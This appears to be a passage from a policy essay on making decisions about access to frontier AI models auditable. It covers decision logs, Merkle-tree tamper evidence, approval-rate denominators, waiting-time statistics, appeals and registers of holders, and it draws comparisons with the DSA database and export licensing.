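The equivalent of a refusal happens earlier, when staff draw up a long list and shorten it. They can log the pool they considered, the rule they used to assemble it ("operators of payment systems in ten countries", say), who proposed each name, and why they dropped each name they did. The record for a dropped organisation would have most of the same fields as record 217, but no stated use or application date.

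The other source is enquiries that the developer turns away. Organisations that hear of an invitation-only programme write to the developer anyway, or ask their account manager. If the developer gives them one public address and logs each message with its date and answer, the log will give a rough measure of demand from outside the pool.

Both records have weaknesses. The developer chooses the pool, and a pool of existing customers would produce a record of careful choices among organisations it already worked with, so the rule for assembling the pool is more useful to an outsider than the list of names dropped from it. Enquiries undercount demand because many organisations won't write to a programme that says it is closed, and those with good contacts will phone someone instead. Both records would be needed even more for the US government's list of trusted partners than for Glasswing, since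 outsiders don't know whether an organisation could apply at all.

### Documents that explain the policy

Individual records show how a reviewer applied a policy, but judging whether the policy still makes sense requires looking at the tier as a whole. Two proposals would have developers make that assessment in writing.

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, argue that every frontier developer should adopt a Responsible Access Policy. The policy would include tests of what a model can do under different forms of access, assessments of different groups of users, and advance commitments about when to grant or revoke access. They summarise the result in an Access Assessment Matrix. Its rows are groups of users (governments and AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public). Its columns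 are styles of access (a chat window, an API for sending requests, an API for retraining the model on the user's own data, and a download of the weights). Each cell gives one of three verdicts: strong evidence suggests that the access would be safe and highly beneficial, more research is needed, or evidence suggests that the risks might outweigh the benefits.

They would support each decision to open a cell with a long report on the tests, the risks and benefits, and what would have to be true for the decision to change, accompanied by a short public document. A companion paper, *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024), recommends that companies publish their criteria for extending access, rolling it back and not releasing a model at all.

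Decision records could be checked against the matrix. If the cell for trusted partners at Tier 2 is favourable and Lantern's reviewers keep refusing such partners, either the matrix is out of date or the reviewers are applying some other rule. The check is weakest at the earlier step, where somebody decides whether a firm is a "trusted partner" or a member of the public. Kembery and Reed recognise this and ask for definitions tight enough that outside watchdogs can tell when a company departs from them. The matrix contains nothing about individual firms, so it can't replace the record of each firm's application.

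Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, starts from a different worry. Restriction delays only those who have no other route to a comparable model. If a well-funded attacker can steal, copy or buy a substitute quickly and a hospital can't, then restriction may hold back the hospital more. Commey therefore proposes a release memorandum, written for decisions on whether to publish a model's weights. It would

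- fix the period over which the decision is to be judged;
- list the classes of people affected, from sophisticated attackers to small defenders;
- give each class's probability of getting the capability under restriction and under release;
- state the evidence for how well each class turns access into harm or protection;
- define what would reopen the decision.

New foreign weights, a marked fall in running costs, evidence that users have removed safeguards, or a failure to deploy promised fixes would trigger a review.

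Commey's model shows why the memorandum needs numbers. Suppose a selected defender takes a random time to turn early access into working protection, at an average rate of μ per year, and an attacker finds a substitute at an average rate of λ per year. The developer plans to release the model to everyone after τ years. The probability that the defender finishes before both the attacker and the public release is

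μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the defender's chance of winning the race against the attacker. The second is the chance that the race ends before the public release. If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4), and the head start lasts one year, the probability is 11.0%. Keeping the model restricted forever would raise it only to 11.1%, because the attackers would usually finish first. With Commey's baseline rates, about five months for defenders and a little over a year for attackers, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. Commey chose all of these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

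Of these rates, an access log could supply only the defenders'. Lantern would have the dates of each grant and each first use, and could ask holders when they deployed their first fix. Commey argues that without such records, nobody can distinguish a head start for defenders from "privileged access that never became protection", which is also one way to describe drift.

### What platforms do when they must give reasons

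Lantern relies on deciders to pick informative reason codes. The largest body of evidence on whether they do comes from content moderation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons and submit a version without personal data to a public database. The European Commission opened the database in September 2023, and by Brandes's count it listed more than 4.7 billion statements in mid-November 2026. Like deciders in an access programme, platforms write their own reasons and choose from a fixed list.

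Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. In 99.8% of them the platform cited a breach of its own terms of service, and in the rest a breach of the law. Terms of service can be precise, but Facebook cited the same section in all its terms-of-service statements. In the compulsory field for the facts of the case, Google Shopping entered one standard text in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok entered a shorter one in 98.5%. AliExpress wrote detailed explanations for about 173,000 decisions on illegal content, some of which named the product and the fault, so a large number of decisions doesn't by itself force a company to use boilerplate.

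Catch-all categories were common as well. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) examined all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. On five of the eight, the most frequent category was "scope of platform service", which covers age limits, language rules, banned goods and nudity. Platforms could add a more specific keyword, but half of the platforms never did. YouTube added one to about 83% of its statements, but it was always "other". The company explained that it had not finished matching its own rules to the list of keywords. X used "other" in 43% of its statements.

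The list of categories itself seems to be partly at fault. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) studied the current version, which has seventeen categories, three of them residual. One residual category, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", has sub-headings for nudity, age restrictions and banned goods, which other categories already cover. Any breach of a specific rule in the terms is also a breach of the terms, so a platform has two accurate descriptions and no rule for choosing between them. They also had a language model sort 447 policy documents into the categories, and 21.4% of the labels it assigned were for that residual category. That result is weak, because a human reader agreed with only about one in eight of the residual labels checked, but the overlap is visible in the published list itself.

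The 99.8% from Kaushal and colleagues comes from a separate field, which records only whether the platform relied on its terms or on the law. Ranucci and colleagues mistakenly cite it as the share of statements in this residual category, but a platform can cite its terms in that field and still name a precise category.

Newer statements look little better. Brandes drew 25, one from each of 25 platforms and nearly all from a single day in November 2026, and checked whether the free text explained why the item fell under the rule. It did not in 18 of them, or in 24 on a stricter reading. One platform had typed the French word for "empty" into the compulsory field for facts. The sample is tiny, and a language model did the grading before Brandes checked it, but the statements show how a company can complete the form without explaining its decision.

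Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, conclude that the database falls short of its legal objectives. *Trading nuance for scale?*, based on 439 million statements, argues that researchers and civil society can use it despite its shortcomings. The researchers above, for example, could count the evasions because the platforms had to file them publicly.

For an access programme, the equivalent of "violated our terms" is "security grounds", which would be true of nearly every refusal in a scheme that exists for security. Lantern's list leaves it out. It has eight codes:

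- identity not verified;
- inadequate security controls;
- stated use outside the tier;
- risk class too high for the tier;
- no capacity;
- government request;
- incomplete application;
- other, with a compulsory explanation.

When grounds overlap, the reviewer enters every ground that would have been enough by itself and marks the main one. Each code needs one fact about the applicant, such as the nine accounts in record 217. Reviewers could still paste the same fact into every record. Brandes found this kind of repetition in an earlier set of example records, which were made from a template and gave the same route of appeal for a labelling dispute as for a software admission. Software has to compare records with one another to find repeated text.

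### Building a log that shows tampering

Records are only as reliable as the people who can edit them. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi et al. of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records. By one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent such changes, but it lets anyone who kept a small piece of earlier data detect them.

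Tamper detection starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, changing one letter produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a string. Before hashing a record, Lantern adds a long random number to it and keeps that number with the record. Otherwise an outsider could guess the contents ("firm X, Tier 2, denied"), hash the guess and see whether the strings matched.

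Lantern could publish all 400 hashes, but a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, reduces them to one. With eight records the steps are:

1. Hash each record, which gives h1 to h8.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair. The pair h3 and h4, for example, gives h34.
3. Do the same with the four results, which gives one hash for records 1 to 4 and one for records 5 to 8.
4. Hash those two together. The result is the root.

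Lantern publishes the root with the date, the number of records and its signature. If an employee later changes record 3, h3 changes, and so do h34, the hash for records 1 to 4, and the root. Anyone who saved the old root will see that the log no longer produces it. A published root also supports the 24-hour rule, because every record it covers must have existed by the time it was published.

An *inclusion proof* shows that one record is in the log without revealing the others. To check record 3, the applicant needs the record and three hashes from Lantern: h4, the hash for records 1 and 2, and the hash for records 5 to 8. The applicant hashes upwards and compares the result with the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2⁸ is 256 and 2⁹ is 512, a proof for a log of 400 entries needs at most nine hashes. Record 217 needs all nine, which take up 288 bytes.

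A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added to the log since the last root. Suppose Lantern published a root at 256 records and another at 400. The first 256 records form one complete branch of the larger tree, so the old root appears in it unchanged. Lantern supplies the hash of the branch that holds the other 144. An outsider hashes the old root together with that hash and should get the new root. If anyone had altered or removed one of the first 256 records, the result would not match. If the old log had been a different size, the proof would take a few more hashes, but never more than ten at 400 records.

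A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show one to a regulator and the other to applicants, each with its own root and valid proofs. To guard against this, outside witnesses, such as a university, an auditor and a civil-society group, each check the consistency proof from the last root they saw and then sign the new one. If there are five witnesses and readers accept only roots with four signatures, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. The drawback is that Lantern can't publish when two witnesses are unavailable.

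This machinery already runs at a vast scale for website certificates, which companies called certificate authorities issue so that sites can prove their identity. In 2011 an intruder at one of these companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified public logs, built as hash trees, in which anyone can look for certificates issued in a site's name. In September 2015 Google found in such a log a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, issued by Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec. The 2013 specification left open how people would compare the roots they had seen, and outside witnesses are one way to do so.

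Certificate Transparency works because browsers enforce it. Since 2018, Chrome has refused new certificates without proof of logging, so a certificate authority that skips the log sells certificates Chrome won't accept. Lantern could do the same for grants by having the cloud companies that resell its model unlock Tier 2 only for accounts with an inclusion proof. This wouldn't work for refusals, because a refused applicant has no access to unlock.

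### Missing and false entries

A hash tree protects only the records entered into it. If a reviewer rejects a firm by phone and opens no record, every proof will still verify. The proofs will also verify if the reviewer gives "inadequate security controls" as the reason when the real reason is that the firm competes with a customer.

Brandes tested the second case on an invented decision about how to label an item of data. One version of the record was true. In the other, Brandes rewrote the dissenting votes as agreement and called the decision unanimous. The false version passed all four automatic checks, and a reader would have found it adequate. Only a record that the decider hadn't written, in this case the voting software's log, could have exposed it.

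The Digital Services Act provides unusual evidence on missing entries because platforms report the same activity twice, as individual statements in the database and as totals in a periodic report. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two for the second half of 2025, after the Commission had standardised the reports. The figures below cover actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service, and they should match across the two sources.

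| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

The two counts are close for Meta's platforms, but YouTube's report has about 176 times as many actions as there are YouTube statements in the database. Different counting methods may explain some of the gaps, and neither figure is necessarily right. Nobody would have noticed a problem from the database alone, even with a hash tree over it.

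Receipts let applicants detect when their applications are left out of the log. When a firm submits its form, Lantern's system automatically returns a signed message with a number, the date, a hash of the application and a promise to log it by the next day. Certificate authorities get a similar signed promise when they submit a certificate. The firm can then ask for an inclusion proof. If Lantern can't produce one, the signed receipt is evidence that the log is incomplete. Logging each application as its own entry would double the log to 800 entries and lengthen each proof by one hash. It would also put the application on record before anyone knew the outcome, so staff couldn't quietly drop embarrassing refusals at the end of the quarter.

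Receipts can expose omissions even if most applicants don't check. If Lantern left out 20 applications and each applicant independently had a one-in-ten chance of checking, the probability that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. For a single omission, it is 10%. Receipts therefore make systematic omission risky, but a decider that deliberately drops one rival's application is fairly unlikely to be caught. Even if the rival notices, it may hesitate to complain about a company whose approval it still wants.

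If Lantern's refusal letter includes the reason code, the supporting fact and the random number used in hashing, the applicant can also check that the logged reason matches the one in the letter. Platforms have no such link between the statement they send a user and the version in the public database. The user's statement must explain how to contest the decision, but the database has no field for this, as both Kaushal and colleagues and Brandes point out. A match doesn't prove that the reason is true, but the letter gives the reason to the person best placed to dispute it.

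Receipts are much less useful in invitation-only programmes. An organisation that staff considered and dropped never applied, so it has no receipt and doesn't know to ask for one.

### Secret decisions and public totals

Some access decisions will stay secret for years, including those based on the government's classified testing. American courts have had a similar problem with orders that let investigators obtain people's electronic data, because judges seal many of these orders and often forbid the company to tell the user. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that would let the public partly check such orders without reading them.

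Its first component is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger. Nobody can read the order from the commitment, and the judge can't later swap in a different order. When investigators then send a demand to a company, they post a commitment to the demand, and the company posts one to its reply. Each party adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement about hidden data is true without showing them the data. For instance, the investigators can prove that their demand stays within what the judge allowed. When the seal ends, the judge reveals the order, and anyone can compare it with the commitment.

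The second component computes totals. Each judge splits a private count into random-looking pieces and sends them to different courts. Each court adds up the pieces it receives and publishes only the sum. For example, suppose three developers refused 12, 30 and 5 government-nominated partners and want to publish only the total. They work modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum, last two digits |
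|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 47 | 80 | 85 | 12 |
| Developer B | 61 | 22 | 47 | 30 |
| Developer C | 90 | 8 | 7 | 05 |
| Server's sum | 98 | 10 | 39 | 47 |

Each server receives one column of what look like random numbers, and even two servers that pooled their columns would learn nothing about any developer's count. The three published sums add up to 147, and the last two digits, 47, are the correct total. Frankle and colleagues had judges send their pieces to the circuit courts above them, so that the calculation followed the existing hierarchy. Their prototype ran efficiently at the scale of the federal judiciary.

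If this scheme were applied to AI access, an agency would post a commitment to each request it made about a developer's partners, and the developer would post one to each request it received. An inspector with the right clearance could open both and check whether one side had recorded "informed" where the other had recorded "directed". To hide a false entry from the inspector, both parties would have to falsify their records in the same way, despite their different interests.

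The totals are harder to carry over to frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers, compared with hundreds of federal judges. In the example, developer A can subtract its own 12 and learn that B and C refused 35 between them. With only two participants, each would learn the other's exact figure. Small totals therefore need further protection, such as statistical noise or suppression. The arithmetic also doesn't stop a developer from entering 5 when the true number was 50. A programme that used this method would need proof that each developer's input equals the number of refusals recorded in its log, and the log would still have to be complete.

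## Counts of grants and denials, waiting times and appeals

With a complete log, Lantern's staff can produce a transparency report by adding up entries. By the end of June they had granted 240 of the 400 applications, denied 60, and returned 40 without a decision because the applicants never supplied the information reviewers asked for. The other 60 were still pending. For simplicity, the example has no applications open at the start of the half-year and no withdrawals.

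### Approval rates and their denominators

Lantern's approval rate depends on which applications it divides by.

| Applications counted | Calculation | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Granted and denied | 240 ÷ 300 | 80% |
| Granted, denied and returned | 240 ÷ 340 | 71% |
| All received | 240 ÷ 400 | 60% |

All three percentages are correct. Reviewers granted 80% of the applications they decided and 71% of all the files they closed, and 60% of all applicants have access so far. A press officer would naturally choose 80%, and many readers would take it for an applicant's chance of success. But even if Lantern granted all 60 pending applications, only 300 of the 400 applicants, or 75%, would have access.

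Export licensing has had this problem for decades. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides, partly on security grounds, who abroad may receive American goods and technology that have military uses. The table's US figures are BIS's counts for fiscal year 2002 and those in its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*. The British figures come from the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). The last two rows are calculated from the others.

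| | US, fiscal 2002 | US, fiscal 2023 | UK standard export licences, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 8,735 | 32,365 | 10,414 |
| Denied | 206 | 580 | 501 |
| Returned, withdrawn or stopped | 1,826 | 4,998 | 1,226 |
| Approved, as a share of approvals and denials | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Approved, as a share of all three outcomes | 81% | 85% | 86% |

In both American years BIS returned almost nine applications for every one it denied, so most unsuccessful applicants never received a refusal. Returned applications affected the approval rate for exports to China even more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the average rate between 2018 and 2022 was 92% without them and 73% with them. CSET's examples of partial figures include a claim by Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that BIS had denied only 8% of licences to blacklisted Chinese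 companies.

BIS's own figures have slanted the other way. In July 2024 it released data on applications involving Chinese companies on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally can't receive controlled American goods without a licence. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024), BIS had reviewed 3,934 such applications since 2018 and approved 2,641. It combined the other 1,293 into one figure for applications denied, revoked or returned. A third of applications failing looks much stricter than 8%, but the combined figure doesn't show how many BIS denied. The approval rate was 67% by number but 38% by value, because BIS approved $335 billion and turned down or returned $545 billion.

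The British refusal rate has a different weakness because its denominator includes applications that needed no licence. The UK government reported a rate of 3.6% for 2025, dividing 508 refusals by all the applications that ended in a licence, a refusal or a finding that the exporter needed no licence. Officials had no reason to refuse the almost 2,900 applications in the last group, and without them the rate is 4.6%.

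Lantern can prevent this kind of argument by publishing the counts themselves, including those for applications still open. The counts have to balance:

pending at the start + received = granted + denied + returned + withdrawn + pending at the end.

For Lantern's first half-year, the equation is 0 + 400 = 240 + 60 + 40 + 0 + 60. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they want and spot any mistake. The British figures for 2024, for example, list 72 appeals finalised, but the 68 refusals upheld and 5 overturned add up to 73.

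BIS has become less informative on this point. In the passage on processing times in its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported processing about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023. It didn't give the number received there or divide the total into approvals, returns and denials. Fewer companies may have applied, or BIS may have left more applications open. BIS also contrasted the more than 2,100 licences that the Biden administration had granted for companies on the Entity List with 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The difference in time periods can't explain so steep a drop. But without the number of applications, it could reflect more denials, more unanswered applications or exporters who had given up applying.

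Counts of refusals by reason are more useful over several years than in one, because changes are easier to interpret and outsiders can ask what caused them. In 2025, 437 of the 508 British refusals cited the risk that goods would reach an undesirable user, a ground almost as broad as "security grounds" would be at Lantern. Officials can cite several grounds for one refusal, and they cited 939 in all. Refusals under a catch-all rule on military use fell from 447 in 2023 to 194 in 2025, while those based on preserving peace and security rose from 3 to 45.

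A programme can publish a great deal about its grants and nothing about its refusals. The US National Institutes of Health keeps genetic and health data on research participants in an archive called dbGaP. Committees decide which scientists may use the controlled parts by comparing each proposed use with the limits in the participants' consent, such as a restriction to research on one disease. Those limits are set before any request arrives, so they are harder to bend than a criterion such as trustworthiness. The archive's public pages list approved requesters and their projects, but readers can't calculate the refusal rate from a list of approvals.

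Drift could move the approval rate in either direction. If Lantern's reviewers began to turn away firms without connections, the rate would fall. Once those firms heard that applying was pointless, many would stop, and the rate would return to its old level or exceed it. CSET describes this effect in export licensing, where applying is slow and expensive and companies that expect a denial mostly don't try. The rate can also rise for innocent reasons, such as clearer criteria that discourage unqualified applicants or better safeguards that let reviewers accept more of the rest.

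Decision-makers can also raise the grant rate on purpose. Suppose Lantern's staff return 30 of the 60 files they meant to deny, calling them incomplete. The rate based on grants and denials rises from 80% to 89% (240 ÷ 270), while the rate based on all closed files stays at 71%. If account managers instead phone those 30 firms beforehand and persuade them not to apply, the rate based on grants and denials is again 89%, and the rate based on all closed files rises to 77% (240 ÷ 310). Lantern should publish the number of enquiries as well as applications, because application counts can't reveal these phone calls.

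### Waiting times when some applications are still open

Suppose ten firms apply to Lantern on the same day. Reviewers decide six of the applications, on days 5, 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30, and the other four are still pending on day 90. The median wait for the six decided applications is 12 days, but this figure leaves out the four firms that have waited longest. Only three of the ten firms had an answer by day 12.

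Statisticians call the four open cases *censored* because each firm has waited at least 90 days, but its full wait is not yet known. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for such data in 1958, and medical researchers use it in trials that end while some patients are still alive. The method tracks the share of applications still waiting. If reviewers decide d applications on a given day and n were open just before, it multiplies the previous share by (1 − d/n), the fraction of those n applications still open.

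| Day of decision | Open just before | Open just after | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | 80% |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 70% |
| 14 | 7 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 6 | 5 | 50% |
| 30 | 5 | 4 | 40% |

The Kaplan–Meier median is the first day on which the share still waiting is half or less, which here is day 20. When the share is exactly half, some software instead reports the midpoint between that day and the next decision, which here would be day 25. The average wait can't be calculated yet because four of the waits haven't ended.

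Simple counting is enough when all ten applications arrive on the same day. The method becomes useful when applications arrive throughout the half-year and the open ones have waited for different lengths of time. Suppose two of the four pending applications had arrived only 12 days before the count. They may or may not still be open on day 20, so it would be wrong to count them as waiting on that day. The method includes them up to day 12 and then drops them. Five applications are open just before the decision on day 14, which reduces the share still waiting to 70% × 4/5 = 56%. The decision on day 20 reduces it to 56% × 3/4 = 42%. The estimated share of firms with an answer by day 20 is therefore 58%, compared with 50% from the simple count.

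The method assumes that files leave the calculation for reasons unrelated to how long they would have waited. The end of a reporting period meets that condition, but a withdrawal usually doesn't, because a firm that gives up after four months was probably facing a longer wait than most. Lantern should therefore report withdrawals separately, with the time each firm had waited. It should also publish the share of applications still open after 30, 90 and 180 days, since a shelved group may not show up in the median. In the example, the share waiting stays at 40% from day 30 to day 90, either because reviewers are stuck on four hard cases or because somebody has put them aside.

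The average for finished cases also gets worse when a decider clears its backlog, so a decider that wants a good average has a reason to leave old applications undecided. The six decided applications took 14.5 days on average. If Lantern decided the other four on day 91, the average for all ten would rise to about 45 days, and Lantern would look three times slower because it had answered everyone.

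BIS reported that it took an average of 62 days on the applications it processed in calendar 2025, compared with 60 in 2024, and noted that this was well under the legal limit of 90 days. Congressional critics and exporters compare the 62 days with the 38 days of fiscal 2023, which makes it look much worse.

Exporters report far longer waits. CSIS, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 technology exporters between January and March 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, and 56% put their average review time above 180 days. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, also heard from 31 companies in July. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reported that 66% of them had licences pending for at least three months and 31% for one to two years.

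The surveys don't show that the official average of 62 days is wrong, since some companies can wait more than a year without contradicting it. Both groups of companies were small and had an interest in faster licences, and companies with bad experiences were more likely to answer. CSIS acknowledges this, and adds that two-thirds of its respondents made semiconductors or related products. BIS's average covers about 30,500 applications for all kinds of goods. It also leaves out pending applications, and several of CSIS's respondents said that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final stage until BIS's leaders decided on a policy. BIS could settle the matter by publishing the number and age of its pending applications.

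Figures by category would also help. BIS had not published an annual report for 2024 or 2025 when Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* appeared, so the article relied on chipmakers' records. These showed that licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. In August 2025 Congress required BIS to send it reports on individual applications when the recipient is on one of two restricted lists and in a country under an American arms embargo. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), these reports include the date of submission and whether BIS approved the licence. The firm's list of their contents does not include the date of the decision, so Congress could see what BIS decided but not calculate how long it took.

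The reported length of a wait also depends on when counting starts and stops. Lantern denied application 217 on 14 April, 42 days after receiving it and 35 days after the file was complete, so it could report either number. Britain's new licensing system counts working days from the applicant's most recent amendment and leaves out days when officials are waiting for information. If Lantern also restarted its count at each amendment and had the firm amend its form on 1 April, the reported wait would be 13 days. The older British system counts from submission, and the UK government warns readers to keep the difference in mind when comparing the two. In 2025 the median was 19 working days on the new system and 20 on the old one. Lantern should report the full time from receipt to notification, and show separately how much of it was spent waiting for the applicant.

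Targets for waiting times can't replace measurements of how long applicants actually wait. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, found that Anthropic reviewed requests for subsidised research access about every four weeks, and OpenAI every four to six. These schedules don't show how long applicants waited, because an applicant can miss several rounds. Britain aims to finish 70% of standard applications within 20 working days, and its published results show that it managed 53% on the new system in 2025.

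The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from US federal agencies, has the most complete rules on reporting waits. Agencies must publish annual counts of requests received, processed and pending, with the grounds for refusals. They must also report median and average waiting times, separately for answered and open requests, group answered requests by response time in 20-day bands, and list the dates of their ten oldest open requests. If an agency shelves an awkward request, it will eventually have to list it there unless it closes the request. Requesters have long complained about "still interested" letters, in which an agency asks whether they still want the records and closes the request if they don't reply.

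Drift would probably lengthen waits for firms without connections but leave the overall median unchanged, since reviewers would still handle familiar customers quickly. Long waits have many other causes. According to a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff, and BIS pointed to a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025. Britain blamed complex cases and the move to a new computer system. CSIS heard something closer to drift, that several companies had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications. CSIS noted that this put smaller companies at a disadvantage. Even if everyone eventually receives the same decision, only those with contacts can plan around it.

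Lavinda found that a grant can stall before anyone uses it, so Lantern should publish the time from grant to first use alongside the waiting times.

### What a reversal rate shows

Of the 60 firms that Lantern denied, 12 appealed, and the appeals panel reversed six of those decisions. The reversals are 50% of the appeals but 10% of all denials. Nobody has reviewed the 48 denials that weren't appealed, so Lantern could have wrongly denied anywhere from six to 54 firms.

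A 50% reversal rate could result from careless first decisions. It could also result from selective appeals, since firms with weak cases may see no point in appealing, and the panel would then receive mostly wrongly decided cases. The rate also depends on the panel's honesty, because a panel that always sided with the reviewers would have a reversal rate of zero however bad their work was.

For comparison, an exporter who is refused an individual licence under British export licensing can appeal. A senior official who took no part in the original decision considers the appeal, along with any new information.

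| | Lantern | UK export licences, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 60 | 508 |
| Appeals decided | 12 | 91 |
| Decisions reversed | 6 | 4 |
| Reversals per 100 appeals | 50 | 4 |
| Reversals per 100 refusals | 10 | 0.8 |

Roughly one in five refused applicants appealed in both cases, though some of the 91 British appeals may concern refusals from the previous year. Lantern's reversal rate is about a dozen times the British rate. British officials may be more accurate than Lantern's, or the senior colleagues who review their decisions may be more deferential than Lantern's panel. Anthropic's reversal rate for early 2026, about 11% of appealed bans, could also depend on both the accuracy of the original decisions and the deference of the reviewers.

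Lantern could draw 12 of the 48 unappealed denials at random and have the panel review them in the same way, without telling it which files came from appeals. If the panel reversed about half of these too, the original decisions would look careless. If it reversed one or none, the better explanation would be that firms chose carefully which denials to appeal. Although the sample is small, it would miss every wrong denial only about 4% of the time if ten of the 48 were wrong. The review would also help firms that had given up but whose denials the panel reversed.

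When drift biases reviewers, reversals on appeal rise if the panel stays independent and fall if the panel becomes biased too. The number of appeals may fall as refused firms lose faith in the process. Better refusal letters could also reduce appeals, because a firm that understands its mistake will fix it and reapply. Appeal counts are therefore hard to interpret without the number of refusals and the number of firms that reapplied.

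A decider can keep appeals down simply by not issuing refusals. At Lantern a firm can appeal only against a decision, so the firms behind the 40 returned applications and the 60 pending ones cannot appeal. Letting any firm appeal after waiting more than, say, 90 days without a decision would close that gap. A decider could also grant appeals on trivial points to look fair, or grant them too late to matter. Britain measures the length of an appeal from the day officials receive it, and the median fell from 106 days in 2024 to 36 in 2025. Neither figure includes the wait for the original decision, which is part of the total delay for a firm that wins. Lantern should therefore report the time from first application to final grant for the six firms that won their appeals.

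### Suspended researchers and the lack of appeals

Independent researchers use AI companies' public accounts to test models for dangerous flaws by trying to make them misbehave, which developers' terms of service generally forbid. To the developer, they look the same as attackers. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, described companies that could suspend these accounts with little transparency about how they enforced their rules, and often with no formal way for the user to get a justification or appeal.

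Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers that year. They cited findings by Longpre's group that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing research in the public interest. Suspensions seemed fairly rare, and OpenAI already had an appeals process. But most of the harm would not appear in a count of suspensions. A researcher who needs an account for other work may decide against a test that could get it suspended, and that decision leaves no suspension, refusal or appeal to count. Attackers don't share this concern, so the rules mainly stop the people most likely to report flaws from looking for them.

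Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, they would promise not to close the accounts of people doing such research. Because an attacker could claim to be a researcher, protection would depend on following the rules, which someone can check afterwards. Independent third parties could also help to tell researchers from attackers, by reviewing researchers in advance or by examining suspensions that seem unfair. In response to an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic safety research.

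Harrington and Vermeulen recommended a fast-track appeal for researchers. They also found that developers, who control research access, could favour projects that suited their own priorities or threatened their business less. In trusted-access programmes, restrictions are often justified by what a model can do, and independent testers are among the few people who can check this. A developer that suspends a tester for breaking its terms may be enforcing a sensible rule or removing someone whose results would weaken the case for keeping the tier closed. Lantern should therefore count suspensions and revocations separately from denials, state how many concerned researchers, and publish how long those researchers were locked out before the panel ruled.

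## Who holds which capability tier

Of the 240 organisations that Lantern admitted by the end of June, 230 hold Tier 1 and only ten hold Tier 2, which lets them write working exploits. The total alone makes Lantern look fairly open. To see who has the strongest version, outsiders need a register of holders that lists everyone with access at each tier and that staff update whenever access changes.

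### The rows of a register

Lantern can build most of its register from the audit trail, since each grant opens a row and an expiry, suspension or revocation closes it. Four rows might look like this.

| Holder | Tier | Country | Sector | Access began | Access ended | Ties to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security firm | Tier 2 | US | Cybersecurity | 2 February 2026 | Still open | Buys its cloud services |
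| Hospital group | Tier 1 | Portugal | Healthcare | 9 March 2026 | 30 May 2026 | None |
| Government cyber agency | Tier 2 | US | Government | 15 December 2025 | Still open | Advises it on the choice of holders |
| The developer | Tier 2 and unreleased models | US | AI | 10 November 2025 | Still open | Not applicable |

The security firm is the competitor mentioned in record 217. If publishing a holder's name would make it a target for attackers, the row could give a category instead, such as "European electricity company".

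The ties column should cover investment in both directions, because a developer may favour its shareholders or the start-ups it has funded. It should also name each holder's parent company, so that two subsidiaries of one group do not look like independent organisations.

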